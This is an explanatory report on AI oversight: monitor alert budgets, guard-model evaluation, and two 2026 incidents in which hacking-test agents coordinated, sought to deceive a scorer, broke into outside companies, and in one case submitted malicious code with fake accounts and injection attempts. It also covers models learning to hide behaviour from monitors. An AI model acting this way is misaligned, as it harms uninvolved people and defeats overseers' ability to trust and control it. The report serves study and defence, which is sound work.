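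The same users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval, 13 times the rate for single commands. A plan is easier to judge because it describes what the agent intends to do and why, whereas a command may be a line of code whose purpose is unclear out of context. A plan also comes at a natural pause, before the work has started.

Users may reject a plan because they prefer a different design or left something out of their request, so the higher rejection rate doesn't show that people are 13 times better at spotting danger in plans. The obvious test would be to repeat the experiment with a dangerous step hidden in a plan, but nobody seems to have done this.

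Still, focusing human attention on a few large decisions makes sense. A developer who gives ten seconds to each of 50 prompts spends more than eight minutes on them, enough to read one plan properly. Commands would still need checking, because the agent may later do something the plan never mentioned. A person could approve the plan, with any deletions, payments and messages to outsiders listed separately, and a guard model could compare each command with it. The person would then see a prompt only when the agent tries to do something important that the plan doesn't cover.

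### Setting an alert budget

The limits for refineries are based on what an operator can do in ten minutes, and the same principle can apply to AI monitors. An alert budget is the number of alerts that reviewers have time to read properly. The team with 20 hours of review time a day can read 400 alerts, but it should plan for fewer. A burst of 2,000 extra alerts takes 100 days to clear if 380 arrive on a normal day, but only 20 days if 300 do.

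With a budget of 300 alerts, the first monitor's 100 leave room for 200 from the second. Most monitors score each action and raise an alert above some threshold, so the company can raise the second monitor's threshold until its alerts fit. Its false positive rate would have to fall from 0.4% to about 0.02%. If it still caught half of the ten harmful actions, and the first monitor had missed those, the team would find all ten each day, compared with five with the first monitor alone and one or two with both monitors and no budget.

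The stricter threshold leaves five harmful actions a day that nobody sees. If that is too many, the company has to hire more reviewers, improve the monitor or let software block some actions without human approval. Leaving the threshold low would only hide the shortage of reviewers, since the extra alerts would sit unread in the queue.

Grouping alerts by cause saves the most time during a storm. Software that tracks which services depend on the database can combine the 121 alerts into one incident, with the database at the top. Grouping by time is simpler but riskier, because it can combine two unrelated faults that happen in the same minute. The IChemE Safety Centre identifies a related problem in plants that display a fault's causes and effects with similar priority.

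Ranking helps when there are still too many alerts to read. The order should reflect both the chance that an alert is real and the harm it could prevent. An alert with a 1% chance of preventing $100,000 of damage is worth $1,000 on average, and should come before one with a 50% chance of preventing $100 of damage. Few alerts should get the top rank, because operators can't use a ranking in which most alarms are urgent. The process standards recommend giving about 80% of alarms low priority, 15% medium and 5% high.

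Some alerts should not exist. HSE's *Why is alarm management an issue?* says that every alarm should be useful, relevant and have a defined response. A few badly set alarms often produce most of the unnecessary alerts. The IChemE Safety Centre calls alarms that repeat often and unnecessarily "bad actors", and in most cases suggests that plants fix these first, because a little work brings a large improvement. Many such alarms switch on and off because a measurement hovers around the limit. An alert that starts when memory use passes 90% and ends only when it falls below 85% will switch on and off much less often.

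An alert rule may still be useful even if nobody has ever acted on its alerts. If 300 alerts from one rule have all been false, the share that are real could still be as high as 1%. That is a good reason to delete a rule about wasted disk space, but if the rule detects an agent copying passwords to an outside website, it would be better to narrow it or have software block the action automatically.

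**Seeded test alerts** show whether reviewers are still paying attention. The company puts known harmful examples into the queue and counts how many the reviewers catch, as Anthropic did with its testers. Twenty a day would take one hour of the team's time and give a usable estimate within a week. Test alerts may also help reviewers catch more real harm, because people are worse at finding things they rarely see. When Wolfe and colleagues (2005) asked volunteers to search cluttered images for tools, they missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. Airports insert false images of weapons into luggage scans for similar reasons. A test alert must not trigger a real response, such as shutting down a customer's agent, and reviewers should learn soon afterwards that it was a test.

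All of these methods except seeding hide some alerts from people, and one of those alerts may be real. For example, while engineers repair the database, an agent that can't reach it might delete the local copies of some records. If the software assumes that every alert from that agent is a symptom of the database fault, nobody will investigate the deletion. A group of alerts should therefore reopen whenever an alert of a new kind or a higher severity joins it. Plant operators can "shelve" a nuisance alarm, which silences it for a limited time so that it returns even if everyone forgets about it.

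Reading a random sample of the suppressed alerts is also sensible, but it is a weak check when real events are rare. If eight of 4,000 suppressed alerts are real, a daily sample of 50 will include a real one only about once every ten days. The company should also keep a full record of alerts, so its engineers can find out after an incident whether a monitor had detected the problem and which rule suppressed the alert.

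## Safety tests that damaged real systems

Before developers release a model, they and government institutes often test whether it could do serious harm, such as breaking into computers. These tests are a kind of oversight because the results help determine which safeguards the model needs. In July 2026, two tests of hacking ability led AI agents to attack uninvolved people and companies.

### How a test can become an attack

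A hacking test gives an agent a target to break into and scores whether it succeeds. The testers usually switch off the filters that block hacking, because a model that refuses every task would look harmless however capable it was. The agent then has an aggressive goal and fewer restraints than a released product, so everyone outside the test depends on the test's isolation for protection.

Running many agents makes a small gap in that isolation more dangerous. If each agent has a 1 in 10,000 chance of escaping, the chance that at least one escapes is about 1% in a test with 100 agents and about 86% in a test with 20,000. If the agents can communicate, the first to escape can also help the others get out.

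### The attack on Hugging Face

OpenAI was testing its models on ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks. In each task, an agent has to exploit a particular flaw in a program and bring back a piece of data, called a flag, as proof. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, each supposed to work alone and without internet access.

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 of the agents communicated on an improvised message board, where they posted more than 70,000 messages and files in less than a week. About 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. Between July 11 and 13, they broke into parts of the company's production systems, obtained credentials and some internal data, and downloaded four private code repositories. According to OpenAI, they also misused accounts or applications belonging to customers of two other services.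 Other agents broke into OpenAI's research systems.

The agents' main goal seems to have been to learn how ExploitGym scored them. Within hours of setting up the message board, they worked out how to produce the correct flag for any task without solving it. But they expected the scorer to read their transcripts and disqualify any flag obtained by cheating, so they looked for ways to deceive the scorer. As far as METR could tell, OpenAI had never set up such a check. If the agents had known this, they could have submitted the flags and would have had much less reason to attack anyone, though OpenAI's test results would have been wrong.

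OpenAI says the agents were looking for solutions to their tasks. The two accounts are compatible, because Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, also lists finding solutions as a motive, though a less common one, in a summary with the same title as METR's report. How common each motive was is uncertain, because AI read most of the transcripts.

The problem was much worse on the 198 of 898 tasks that no model had ever solved, some of which probably can't be solved in the intended way. These tasks made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to be discussed there as a solved one. Agents that OpenAI allowed to reason for longer were also more likely to join the board.

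OpenAI had several warnings. On June 27 a security alert led staff to an earlier ExploitGym run in which agents were already using a message board, but the staff on call advised that the run didn't need to stop. On July 5 engineers found that agents had taken control of an internal server. They made repairs, and hacking tests resumed on July 7. OpenAI next detected suspicious activity on July 19. Hugging Face had announced the break-in three days earlier, without knowing who was responsible.

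### The malicious code in a public project

The second incident happened while the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) was comparing two simulated networks by having seven models try to break into them. Its *Incident Report* describes 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of the 122 runs. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions, in nine of its 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two.

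In the most serious case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real open-source project. It created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer to accept the code, and tried to trick other people's AI coding assistants into running harmful instructions. The maintainer rejected the code. AISI has found no evidence of real-world harm, but it says the outcome in several cases depended on someone's vigilance rather than a technical barrier.

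No agent had to escape to do this, because AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access so they could download tools. It had also switched off the developers' hacking filters. It hadn't told the agents to leave outsiders alone, because it thought models trained to behave well wouldn't need to be told. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions also led the agent to believe the task had no legitimate solution, but agents sometimes behaved the same way when they had everything they needed.

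### What happened when AISI replayed the attack

Mythos 5 had described the people it was attacking as characters in the exercise. To find out whether this belief explained the attack, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, replayed the incident without internet access:

1. They stopped the recorded run just before Mythos 5 submitted the malicious code and had the model summarise its work so far, as agents often do during long tasks.
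2. They added up to 16 pieces of information to the summary, indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test.
3. They let the model continue for up to 50 turns while another program simulated the results of its actions.
4. Separately, they asked the model whether an attack would be within the rules and whether it would harm a real person.

After about four additions, Mythos 5 usually answered that the attack would be harmful and against the rules, but it still attacked in every sample, even with all 16 additions. When the researchers also added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it attacked in three of 25 samples (12%), though with so few samples the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 3% to 31%. The plain prohibition reduced attacks far more than facts about the victim did, but it didn't reliably prevent them. The researchers note that such rules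 would normally appear in the task instructions instead of in a summary.

Mythos 5 also gave poor reasons for thinking that the maintainer was simulated. For example, it inferred that the maintainer was an AI because the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant. A human programmer who uses such an assistant would have the same file, so it isn't evidence either way. Every clearly invalid reason that the researchers found supported the conclusion that allowed the attack to continue. They call this "motivated reasoning" and suspect that it comes from training that rewards finished tasks, but they didn't have the training data to confirm it.

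Next they built 100 new simulated scenarios and tested eight models.

| Model | Runs with an attempt to deliver malicious code | Main reason given in the other runs |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Against the rules or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Against the rules or harmful |
| Opus 5 | 1% | Against the rules or harmful |
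| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Against the rules or harmful |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | Against the rules or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

GPT-5.5's score of zero is less reassuring than Opus 5.5's, because GPT-5.5 mostly held back when an attack looked too difficult. The low scores of the newer Claude models are also hard to interpret, because these models considered that they might be in a test of their behaviour much more often than Mythos 5, which did so in only 2% of runs. They may behave better in general, or only when they suspect such a test. GPT-6 Astra stated in 89% of runs that the results of its actions were made up, and it might have acted differently if it had thought they were real.

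### Whether the tests caused the harm

Neither attack would have happened without the test, so by that standard both are iatrogenic. The testers' setup also made attacks more likely. Willison found it "entirely unsurprising" that AISI's agents attacked real targets when they had internet access and no hacking filters. OpenAI reports that its models' tendency to attack systems outside the test can fall by a factor of more than 100 when the models run with the instructions and software its customers use.

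The main counterargument is that the tests exposed a tendency the models already had. OpenAI reviewed its training records and found that it had sometimes rewarded agents for exploring systems outside their task, and that this behaviour became more common during training. A released model might have shown the same tendency and done more harm. One of the investigators, on the blog Planned Obsolescence, called the Hugging Face attack "a major warning shot" and said it might be the last.

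This argument is weaker for OpenAI's incident than it seems, because the model that did most of the damage was a research prototype the company didn't intend to release. Even with the normal safeguards, though, a released model might have done a lot of damage in total. If the safeguards cut attacks per task by 99%, but customers gave the model 1,000 times as many tasks that were just as likely to prompt an attack without safeguards, there would be ten times as many attacks.

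It would be fairer to compare the test that took place with one that could have revealed the tendency without reaching anyone outside, but both sides compare it with no test at all. Suppose a dangerous model would do $10 million of damage after release. A test with access to real targets always reveals the danger but does $2 million of damage itself, so it saves $8 million. A sealed test that reveals the danger 90% of the time and does no damage saves $9 million on average. It also doesn't harm outsiders who never agreed to take part.

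Sealed tests seem able to find this behaviour, since Mythos 5 attacked in most of AISI's 100 scenarios. However, the researchers already knew what to look for, and sealed tests will become less informative if models get better at recognising them. The incidents taught researchers something valuable, but they could probably have learned most of it without real victims. On this comparison, both attacks were iatrogenic, although AISI's did little or no lasting damage.

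### Lawsuits, inquiries and new rules for testers

California sued OpenAI on November 16, 2026, alleging that the attack on Hugging Face was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards*. The warnings in June and early July may matter to that claim. OpenAI accepts that, with hindsight, some early signals could have led to an earlier response, but says the agents used previously unknown flaws.

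By mid-October the European Commission had reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic how they test and contain their models (The Next Web, *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports*, 2026). Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of both companies as soon as December. Some lawyers argue that the EU's AI Act doesn't cover such tests because it exempts research. If they are right, a company might face less scrutiny under the Act for an attack during a test than for the same attack by a product, even though the victim would lose just as much.

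AISI has stopped giving agents open internet access by default in its hacking tests, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). It is also adding monitoring that can block an action while a test is running. AISI's general security monitoring caught the July attack, and staff stopped every run within an hour of the alert, but by then the unsanctioned activity had been going on for about three days.

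OpenAI now also monitors its models' reasoning during training and tests. It aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of concerning activity. Staff who respond to a severe alert are expected to pause the work if they can't establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is false. The company estimates that this monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. The Decoder reports that METR wants companies to log all such incidents and have independent researchers investigate the worst.

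### Precautions for dangerous tests

Testers should confirm that every target is simulated before an agent starts. Anthropic found four other incidents in which Claude was told it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected it to the real internet. An ordinary program can check for this by trying to reach an outside address from inside the test, and it should repeat this during the run in case the settings change. The check must also cover indirect routes through shared internal services, since OpenAI's agents had no direct internet connection.

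The model shouldn't decide which targets are real. Mythos 5's reasoning about this was wrong, and a monitor that relied on that reasoning could make the same mistake. Järviniemi and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that one of its monitors would probably have missed a similar incident for this reason. A fixed list of permitted addresses, enforced by software that the agent can't change, avoids the problem.

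Testers should keep each safeguard on unless removing it is the point of the test. Measuring hacking ability requires switching off a filter that blocks hacking, but not a guard model that blocks actions against anyone outside the test. Such a guard doesn't lower the score of an agent that attacks only its assigned target. In OpenAI's early experiments, the reviewing model it offers to customers would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run examined. Testers should also tell the agent plainly what is off limits. This takes almost no effort, though it wasn't enough by itself in the replays.

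Testers should confirm that every task has a solution, because agents with impossible tasks were much more likely to look for a way around the rules. This isn't always possible, particularly when testing whether a model can do something nobody has done before. Testers can then give the agent a way to report that it is stuck, limit how long it works, and start with a few dozen agents before launching thousands.

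Somebody with the authority to stop a test should watch it at least as closely as a released product. Pausing a test by mistake wastes some computing time and delays the results, but no customer is waiting for an answer. Tests should therefore fail closed, meaning that they stop automatically if the monitoring breaks or nobody responds to an alert.

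## Finding out whether an oversight layer helps overall

An oversight layer can cause failures and still be worth having if it prevents more harm than it causes. To find out whether it does, its owner has to weigh the harm it prevents against the harmless work it blocks, the load it adds, the new ways it can make the system fail, and the attention it takes from people.

Suppose a company's agents carry out 100,000 tasks a month and, without a guard model, would make ten serious mistakes costing $20,000 each. The guard stops eight of them. These figures and the costs below are invented.

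| Part of the account | Dollars a month | How to estimate it |
|---|---|---|
| Harm prevented: 8 mistakes | +160,000 | Turn the guard on and off at random |
| Wrongful blocks: 2,000 at $10 each | −20,000 | Run the guard without letting it block |
| Added load: computing for the checks | −15,000 | Count model calls, including during recovery |
| New ways to fail: one $240,000 outage a year | −20,000 | Break the guard on purpose |
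| Attention: 1,000 reviews at $5 each | −5,000 | Time the reviewers |
| Net benefit | +100,000 | |

The largest figure is also the least certain. If the agents would have made only three serious mistakes a month and the guard stopped 80% of them, it would prevent $48,000 of harm and cost $60,000. A month of records without the guard may not show whether the average is three or ten. By chance, an average of ten can produce about 4 to 17 mistakes in a month and an average of three can produce 0 to 7, so a month with five mistakes is consistent with either.

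The guard should also get credit only for preventing harm that nothing else would have stopped. If the company's written rules already block six of those eight mistakes, the guard prevents only $40,000 of additional harm and costs $60,000.

### Running the check without letting it block

In shadow mode, a check examines real traffic and records what it would have blocked, but cannot block anything. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends shadow mode for most safety-critical networks before engineers let a new AI controller act on any real traffic.

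According to *Constitutional Classifiers++*, the 0.05% figure for Anthropic's newer weapons classifiers comes from a shadow-mode test. Even if every flag was wrong, the classifiers would have wrongly blocked no more than 0.05%, so shadow mode can give an upper bound on wrongful blocks before anyone reads the flagged conversations.

Shadow mode can also show what a new check adds to an old one. *Owner-Harm* (2026) describes a guard called Nous that ran alongside a set of written rules for more than 11 days, covering 30,204 calls. Nous flagged 157 calls that the rules had let through and that its developer counted as harmful, plus four that were harmless. But the developer reviewed only a sample of the 157 and already knew the guard's verdicts. Most of the 157, like all four wrongful flags, were ambiguous cases in which an agent read something and then sent it somewhere. If an independent reviewer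 found one in ten of the 157 harmless, wrongful flags would rise from 4 to about 20.

A check has to be tested with the settings it will use in service. In tests described in *Parallax* (2026), a guard blocked none of 50 legitimate actions with its default settings and 18 of the same 50 at maximum security. Most of the 18 blocks came from a classifier that was trained to recognise attacks in text and misclassified ordinary commands as attacks. With only 50 actions tested, the result of zero at the default settings is still compatible with a true false positive rate of up to about 6%.

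Shadow mode can't show what an agent does after it is blocked. The agent might find a safer route, give up or look for a way around the guard. Shadow mode also can't show whether people become careless once they rely on the guard.

### Turning the layer on and off at random

To measure these effects, the company can randomly assign each task to run with or without the guard, then compare how many tasks finish, what they cost and how many do serious harm. It should assign whole tasks rather than single actions, because blocking one action changes what the agent does next.

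Such a test needs far more tasks to measure rare harms than to measure common drawbacks. If the guard lowers the share of tasks completed from 92% to 90%, about 3,200 tasks in each group give an 80% chance of detecting the drop. If it cuts serious mistakes from ten per 100,000 tasks to two, detecting the change takes about 150,000 tasks in each group. That is three months of the company's work, and the unguarded group would make about 12 extra mistakes, costing $240,000.

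A company can test the guard with fewer tasks by running deliberately dangerous ones in a sealed copy of the system. If agents make a serious mistake in 10% of those tasks without the guard and 2% with it, about 135 tasks in each group are enough to detect the difference. The company then has to judge how closely the planted dangers resemble real ones. On real work, it can limit the random test to actions it can undo.

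Nobody seems to have published a randomised trial of a guard model on agents' real work. The hospital trial of sepsis alerts suggests that one is feasible, since doctors ran it even though patients' lives were at stake.

### Breaking the layer on purpose

Fault injection means deliberately causing a failure to see what happens. Engineers can make the guard unreachable, delay its answers by 30 seconds, garble its verdicts, or make it block or approve everything. They then check whether the system fails open or closed as its owners intended, how many tasks stop, and how soon anyone notices. A guard that approves everything is the easiest fault to miss because no task stops, so the test needs to include a harmful action that the guard should block.

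Wu (2026), in *Mechanizing the User's Eye*, reports a small-scale version of this test. Wu runs an AI system that writes daily digests and built an observer to catch when the system turns an internal error into plausible but false text. Wu disabled the observer's five rules one at a time and confirmed that the observer missed a past incident each time, so every rule was needed to catch at least one incident.

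With every rule on, Wu's observer caught all six known failures in the test and raised no false alarms on four clean examples, but it missed all four failures of a new kind. In addition, 16 of the system's 24 past incidents had left nothing in the text for an observer to find. The evidence so far shows only that the observer can prevent repeats of some old failures.

The observer also failed silently ten times during development. It corrupted its own evidence file and twice reported that a working safeguard had failed. At one point, the connection meant to put its verdicts into effect did nothing. An earlier audit tool on the same system could apply its own fixes and caused three incidents, after which Wu made a rule that audits may only observe.

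Wu first ran the observer in shadow mode and found a recurring false alarm on the first day. Before reading the rest of the shadow data, Wu wrote down the conditions for letting the observer's alarms take effect, because people who build a check want it to succeed. In the first 12 days after its alarms took effect, the observer raised none. Wu rightly reported its accuracy as undefined rather than calling this a success, since an observer that raises no alarms may have nothing to find or may be broken.

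A guard can also keep causing delays after it has been restored. Suppose it can handle 100 checks a second and normally receives 80. A ten-minute outage leaves 48,000 checks waiting, and the guard needs another 40 minutes to clear them because it can only work through 20 a second on top of its normal load. A load test at a steady 80 checks a second would not reveal this delay. The test should include an outage and, like a drill for an off switch, continue until service has returned to normal.

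### One request and 24 model calls

A recovery test can also reveal when retries and repairs in different layers multiply the number of model calls. Suppose an agent's software makes up to four attempts at a step, a validator allows up to three rounds of repair, and each attempt calls two models, the agent and its guard. In the worst case, the guard times out on the first three attempts and responds on the fourth, but the validator then rejects the result. That round takes eight calls. If all three rounds go this way, one request leads to 4 × 3 × 2 = 24 model calls, compared with two when everything works.

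As with repair loops, the remedy is a single budget, which here travels with the request:

1. The request starts with, say, eight model calls and a deadline one minute away.
2. Before each attempt, the software deducts two calls, one for the agent and one for the guard. Reserving both means the agent never proposes an action that the guard has no call left to check.
3. Each component passes the remaining budget to the next. The validator can start another round only if at least two calls and enough time remain.
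4. When the calls or the time run out, the request ends with a final error that no other layer may retry.

In the worst case above, the first round uses all eight calls and the request ends there. Some requests that would have succeeded on the tenth call now fail, so a budget that is too small also causes wrongful blocks. The company can use its own records to set the budget, for example high enough to cover 99.9% of the tasks that eventually succeed.

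An agent that splits its work among helpers must divide the budget instead of copying it. If six calls remain and each of three helpers receives a copy, they can make 18 calls in total. The budget also covers only one request. During an outage, every request might use its full eight calls, which is four times the normal load. The service therefore still needs a retry budget that covers all requests.

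### Harm in Claude Code's flagged sessions

Anthropic has published a non-random comparison of its guard model with manual approval in real work. It examined Claude Code sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, using only accounts that had agreed to this use of their data. A model graded each session for the severity of any harm and for how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Serious harm meant damage on the scale of deleting rows from a live database. The grader found serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested in 6.3% of manually approved sessions and 2.4% of auto mode sessions.

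Auto mode was not yet the default, so most of its users had chosen it, and their skills or projects may have differed from those of people who approved commands by hand. A bigger problem is that the percentages cover only flagged sessions. Suppose each mode had 10,000 sessions, 20 of them with serious harm, and Anthropic's systems flagged all the harmful ones. If they flagged 317 manual sessions and 833 auto mode sessions in total, the shares with serious harm would be 6.3% and 2.4%, even though the guard had made no difference. This could happen if, for example, a blocked command counted as a reason to flag a session. Anthropic did not report how many sessions it flagged in each mode.

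The comparison could also be biased against auto mode, because people leave it working for hours, which gives an agent more time to do harm. The experiment with 1,053 testers favors auto mode, as the session data do, so auto mode probably does prevent more harm than typical manual approval. But the company in the example shouldn't include a 62% reduction in its account. The comparison also omits wrongful blocks and has no group of sessions without any check.

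Anthropic also reports that auto mode users at its business customers submit about 25% more code changes. The same doubt applies, because the most active programmers may have adopted auto mode first.

An update to a guard needs its own count of gains and losses. Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for safety, attacked auto mode with synthetic examples, and Anthropic strengthened the guard in response. On attacks that Anthropic had not seen, the updated guard caught about half of those the old version had missed, but missed about 2% of those the old version had caught. If the old version missed 12 attacks in 100, the updated guard would catch about six of those and miss about two that the old version caught. Anthropic did not say how the update affected wrongful blocks.

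### Safety instructions in groups of agents

In experiments on safety instructions, the researcher decides which agents receive them, so users' own choices don't skew the comparison, but harm is hard to measure. Fukui, a forensic psychiatrist, ran 1,584 simulations, each with ten AI agents living in a residential facility under an authority figure. Over 15 turns, scripted events escalated from minor friction to forced intimacy, exclusion and enforced silence. In each run, none, some or all of the agents received short instructions to refuse to take part in abuse and to protect vulnerable people.

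Fukui scored behaviour by counting keywords and markers in what the agents wrote, and converted each count into standard deviations above or below the average. The main score, which he calls collective pathology, is

private thoughts + sexual content − protective language.

In the first 150 runs, all with Llama 3.3 70B, raising the share of instructed agents from none to all lowered the average score from 1.27 to −1.22 in English but raised it from −0.52 to 1.00 in Japanese. The Japanese increase is much less certain, with a plausible range from almost nothing to nearly two standard deviations. The paper's abstract describes all four studies as preregistered, but this one was exploratory, and Fukui had not predicted the reversal between languages.

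Fukui's explanation is that protective remarks took a different form in Japanese. About 89% of them were appeals to group harmony, compared with 41% in English. These appeals, such as urging everyone to support one another, did nothing to stop a particular act.

However, a higher score doesn't necessarily mean worse behaviour. An agent that names sexual abuse to object to it may add to the count of sexual content, and an agent that thinks privately before refusing adds to the count of private thoughts. When the script called for forced intimacy, fully instructed agents refused 74% of the time in Japanese and 37% in English. When the script called for silence, the instructions raised the refusal rate in Japanese from 52% to 74%. These refusals suggest that the instructions helped the Japanese groups.

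Fukui then ran 1,174 simulations in 16 languages. The instructions lowered the score in eight languages and raised it in the other eight. The largest increases were in Dutch, Italian and French, but the combined increase across the eight languages where the score rose was not statistically significant.

A second score, which Fukui calls dissociation, adds private thoughts and protective language and subtracts sexual content. It rose in 15 of the 16 languages. But an agent that simply obeyed the instructions, by speaking up for others and avoiding sexual content, would also raise this score, so some of the increase comes from how the score is defined.

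The corrective instruction told agents to address people by name instead of speaking to the whole group. Fukui borrowed the idea from group therapy with offenders. In Japanese, agents referred to individuals far more often, but about 86% of their protective remarks were still appeals to harmony. With the correction, the average pathology score was 0.43 in Japanese and 0.49 in English, compared with −0.12 for the standard safety instructions alone. The English version did significantly worse than no instructions. The groups were too small and varied too widely to show clearly whether either version was worse than the standard instructions.

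Fukui repeated the basic comparison on two other models, GPT-4o-mini and Qwen3-Next-80B. In English, the instructions lowered the score on all three models, though not significantly on Qwen. In Japanese, only Llama's score rose. The standard safety instructions were in English even when the conversation was in Japanese, so Llama may have had trouble applying them there. Fukui acknowledges this simpler explanation but did not test a Japanese translation of the instructions on their own.

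In a separate paper with the same main title, Fukui makes the much broader claim that iatrogenic harm is part of what alignment is, not a side effect of it. The evidence is 262 simulations with four agents each, some of which tested a filter that removed one agent's sexual remarks. In seven of eight combinations of model and language, the pathology score was higher when the filter was hidden from the agents than when they knew about it. But after correction for multiple tests, the hidden filter significantly raised the score over having no filter in only one of the eight.

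Fukui describes a filter that creates its own triggers, based on the finding that the hidden filter removed remarks more often than the visible one. In his limitations section, he says that this feedback loop is a theoretical prediction that no single run demonstrated, and that he devised the dissociation score after seeing the pattern he used it to describe. Where he varied the safety constraints directly, he changed only the prompts given to an already trained model. The results therefore can't establish that alignment training causes harm.

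Fukui's later paper, *Invisible Orchestrators Suppress Protective Behavior and Dissociate Power-Holders* (2026), weakens the claim further. In 365 runs with Claude Sonnet 4.5, ethical instructions had no significant effect on the dissociation score. They did reduce the number of phrases he counts as signs of deliberation, but every group given a faulty software plan still found at least one of the three errors planted in it. Llama did badly in small pilots of the same task, where the share of its groups that found any error fell from 89% in the first to 11% in the third, so it may be a poor model for studying groups of agents.

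The studies still suggest that a company that writes its safety instructions in English should test its agents in every language they use, with and without those instructions. People who speak each language should judge what the agents did.

### When to remove a layer

A layer is a candidate for removal when the harm and expense it causes outweigh even a generous estimate of the harm that it alone prevents. This can happen because another layer now catches the same mistakes, or because the company has made those mistakes easy to undo.

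Running an oversight layer on fewer tasks is often better than removing it. In the example where written rules already stop six of the eight mistakes, the guard costs $20,000 a month more than the harm it prevents. Suppose the two mistakes that only the guard catches always occur in the 20% of tasks that involve deletions or payments. If the company runs the guard only on those tasks and the guard's costs fall in proportion, it pays $12,000 a month to prevent $40,000 of harm.

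The fact that a guard has caught nothing is weak evidence for removing it. If a guard that would catch any serious mistake has seen none in 100,000 tasks, the true rate could still be as high as three per 100,000. At $20,000 each, those three mistakes would cost $60,000, as much as the guard costs in a month. If each mistake cost $2 million, even a million tasks without one would be consistent with an average loss of $600,000 a month. A monitor may also catch nothing because the model has learned to hide the behaviour. Baker and colleagues found in 2025 that penalising a model in training for what a monitor sees can teach it to do this. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (Wong, Engels and Nanda, 2026) found the same with other kinds of monitor.

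The accidents a guard prevents are also easy to overlook. Anthropic says auto mode stopped one of its own agents from shutting down programs across about 2,000 groups of containers and from making deletions that would have ended training jobs on hundreds of GPUs. Preventing one such accident could outweigh months of small delays. Some filters also deter people from trying to misuse a system, and that benefit doesn't appear in counts of blocked requests.

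A company that still wants to remove a guard can do it in stages. It should first write down what result would make it keep the guard. It should then switch the guard to shadow mode for actions it can undo, so that wrongful blocks stop immediately but the log still shows what the guard would have caught. For irreversible actions, the guard should keep blocking until a replacement has caught the same planted dangers in a sealed test. The company should also practise turning the guard back on, since it may need to do so quickly.
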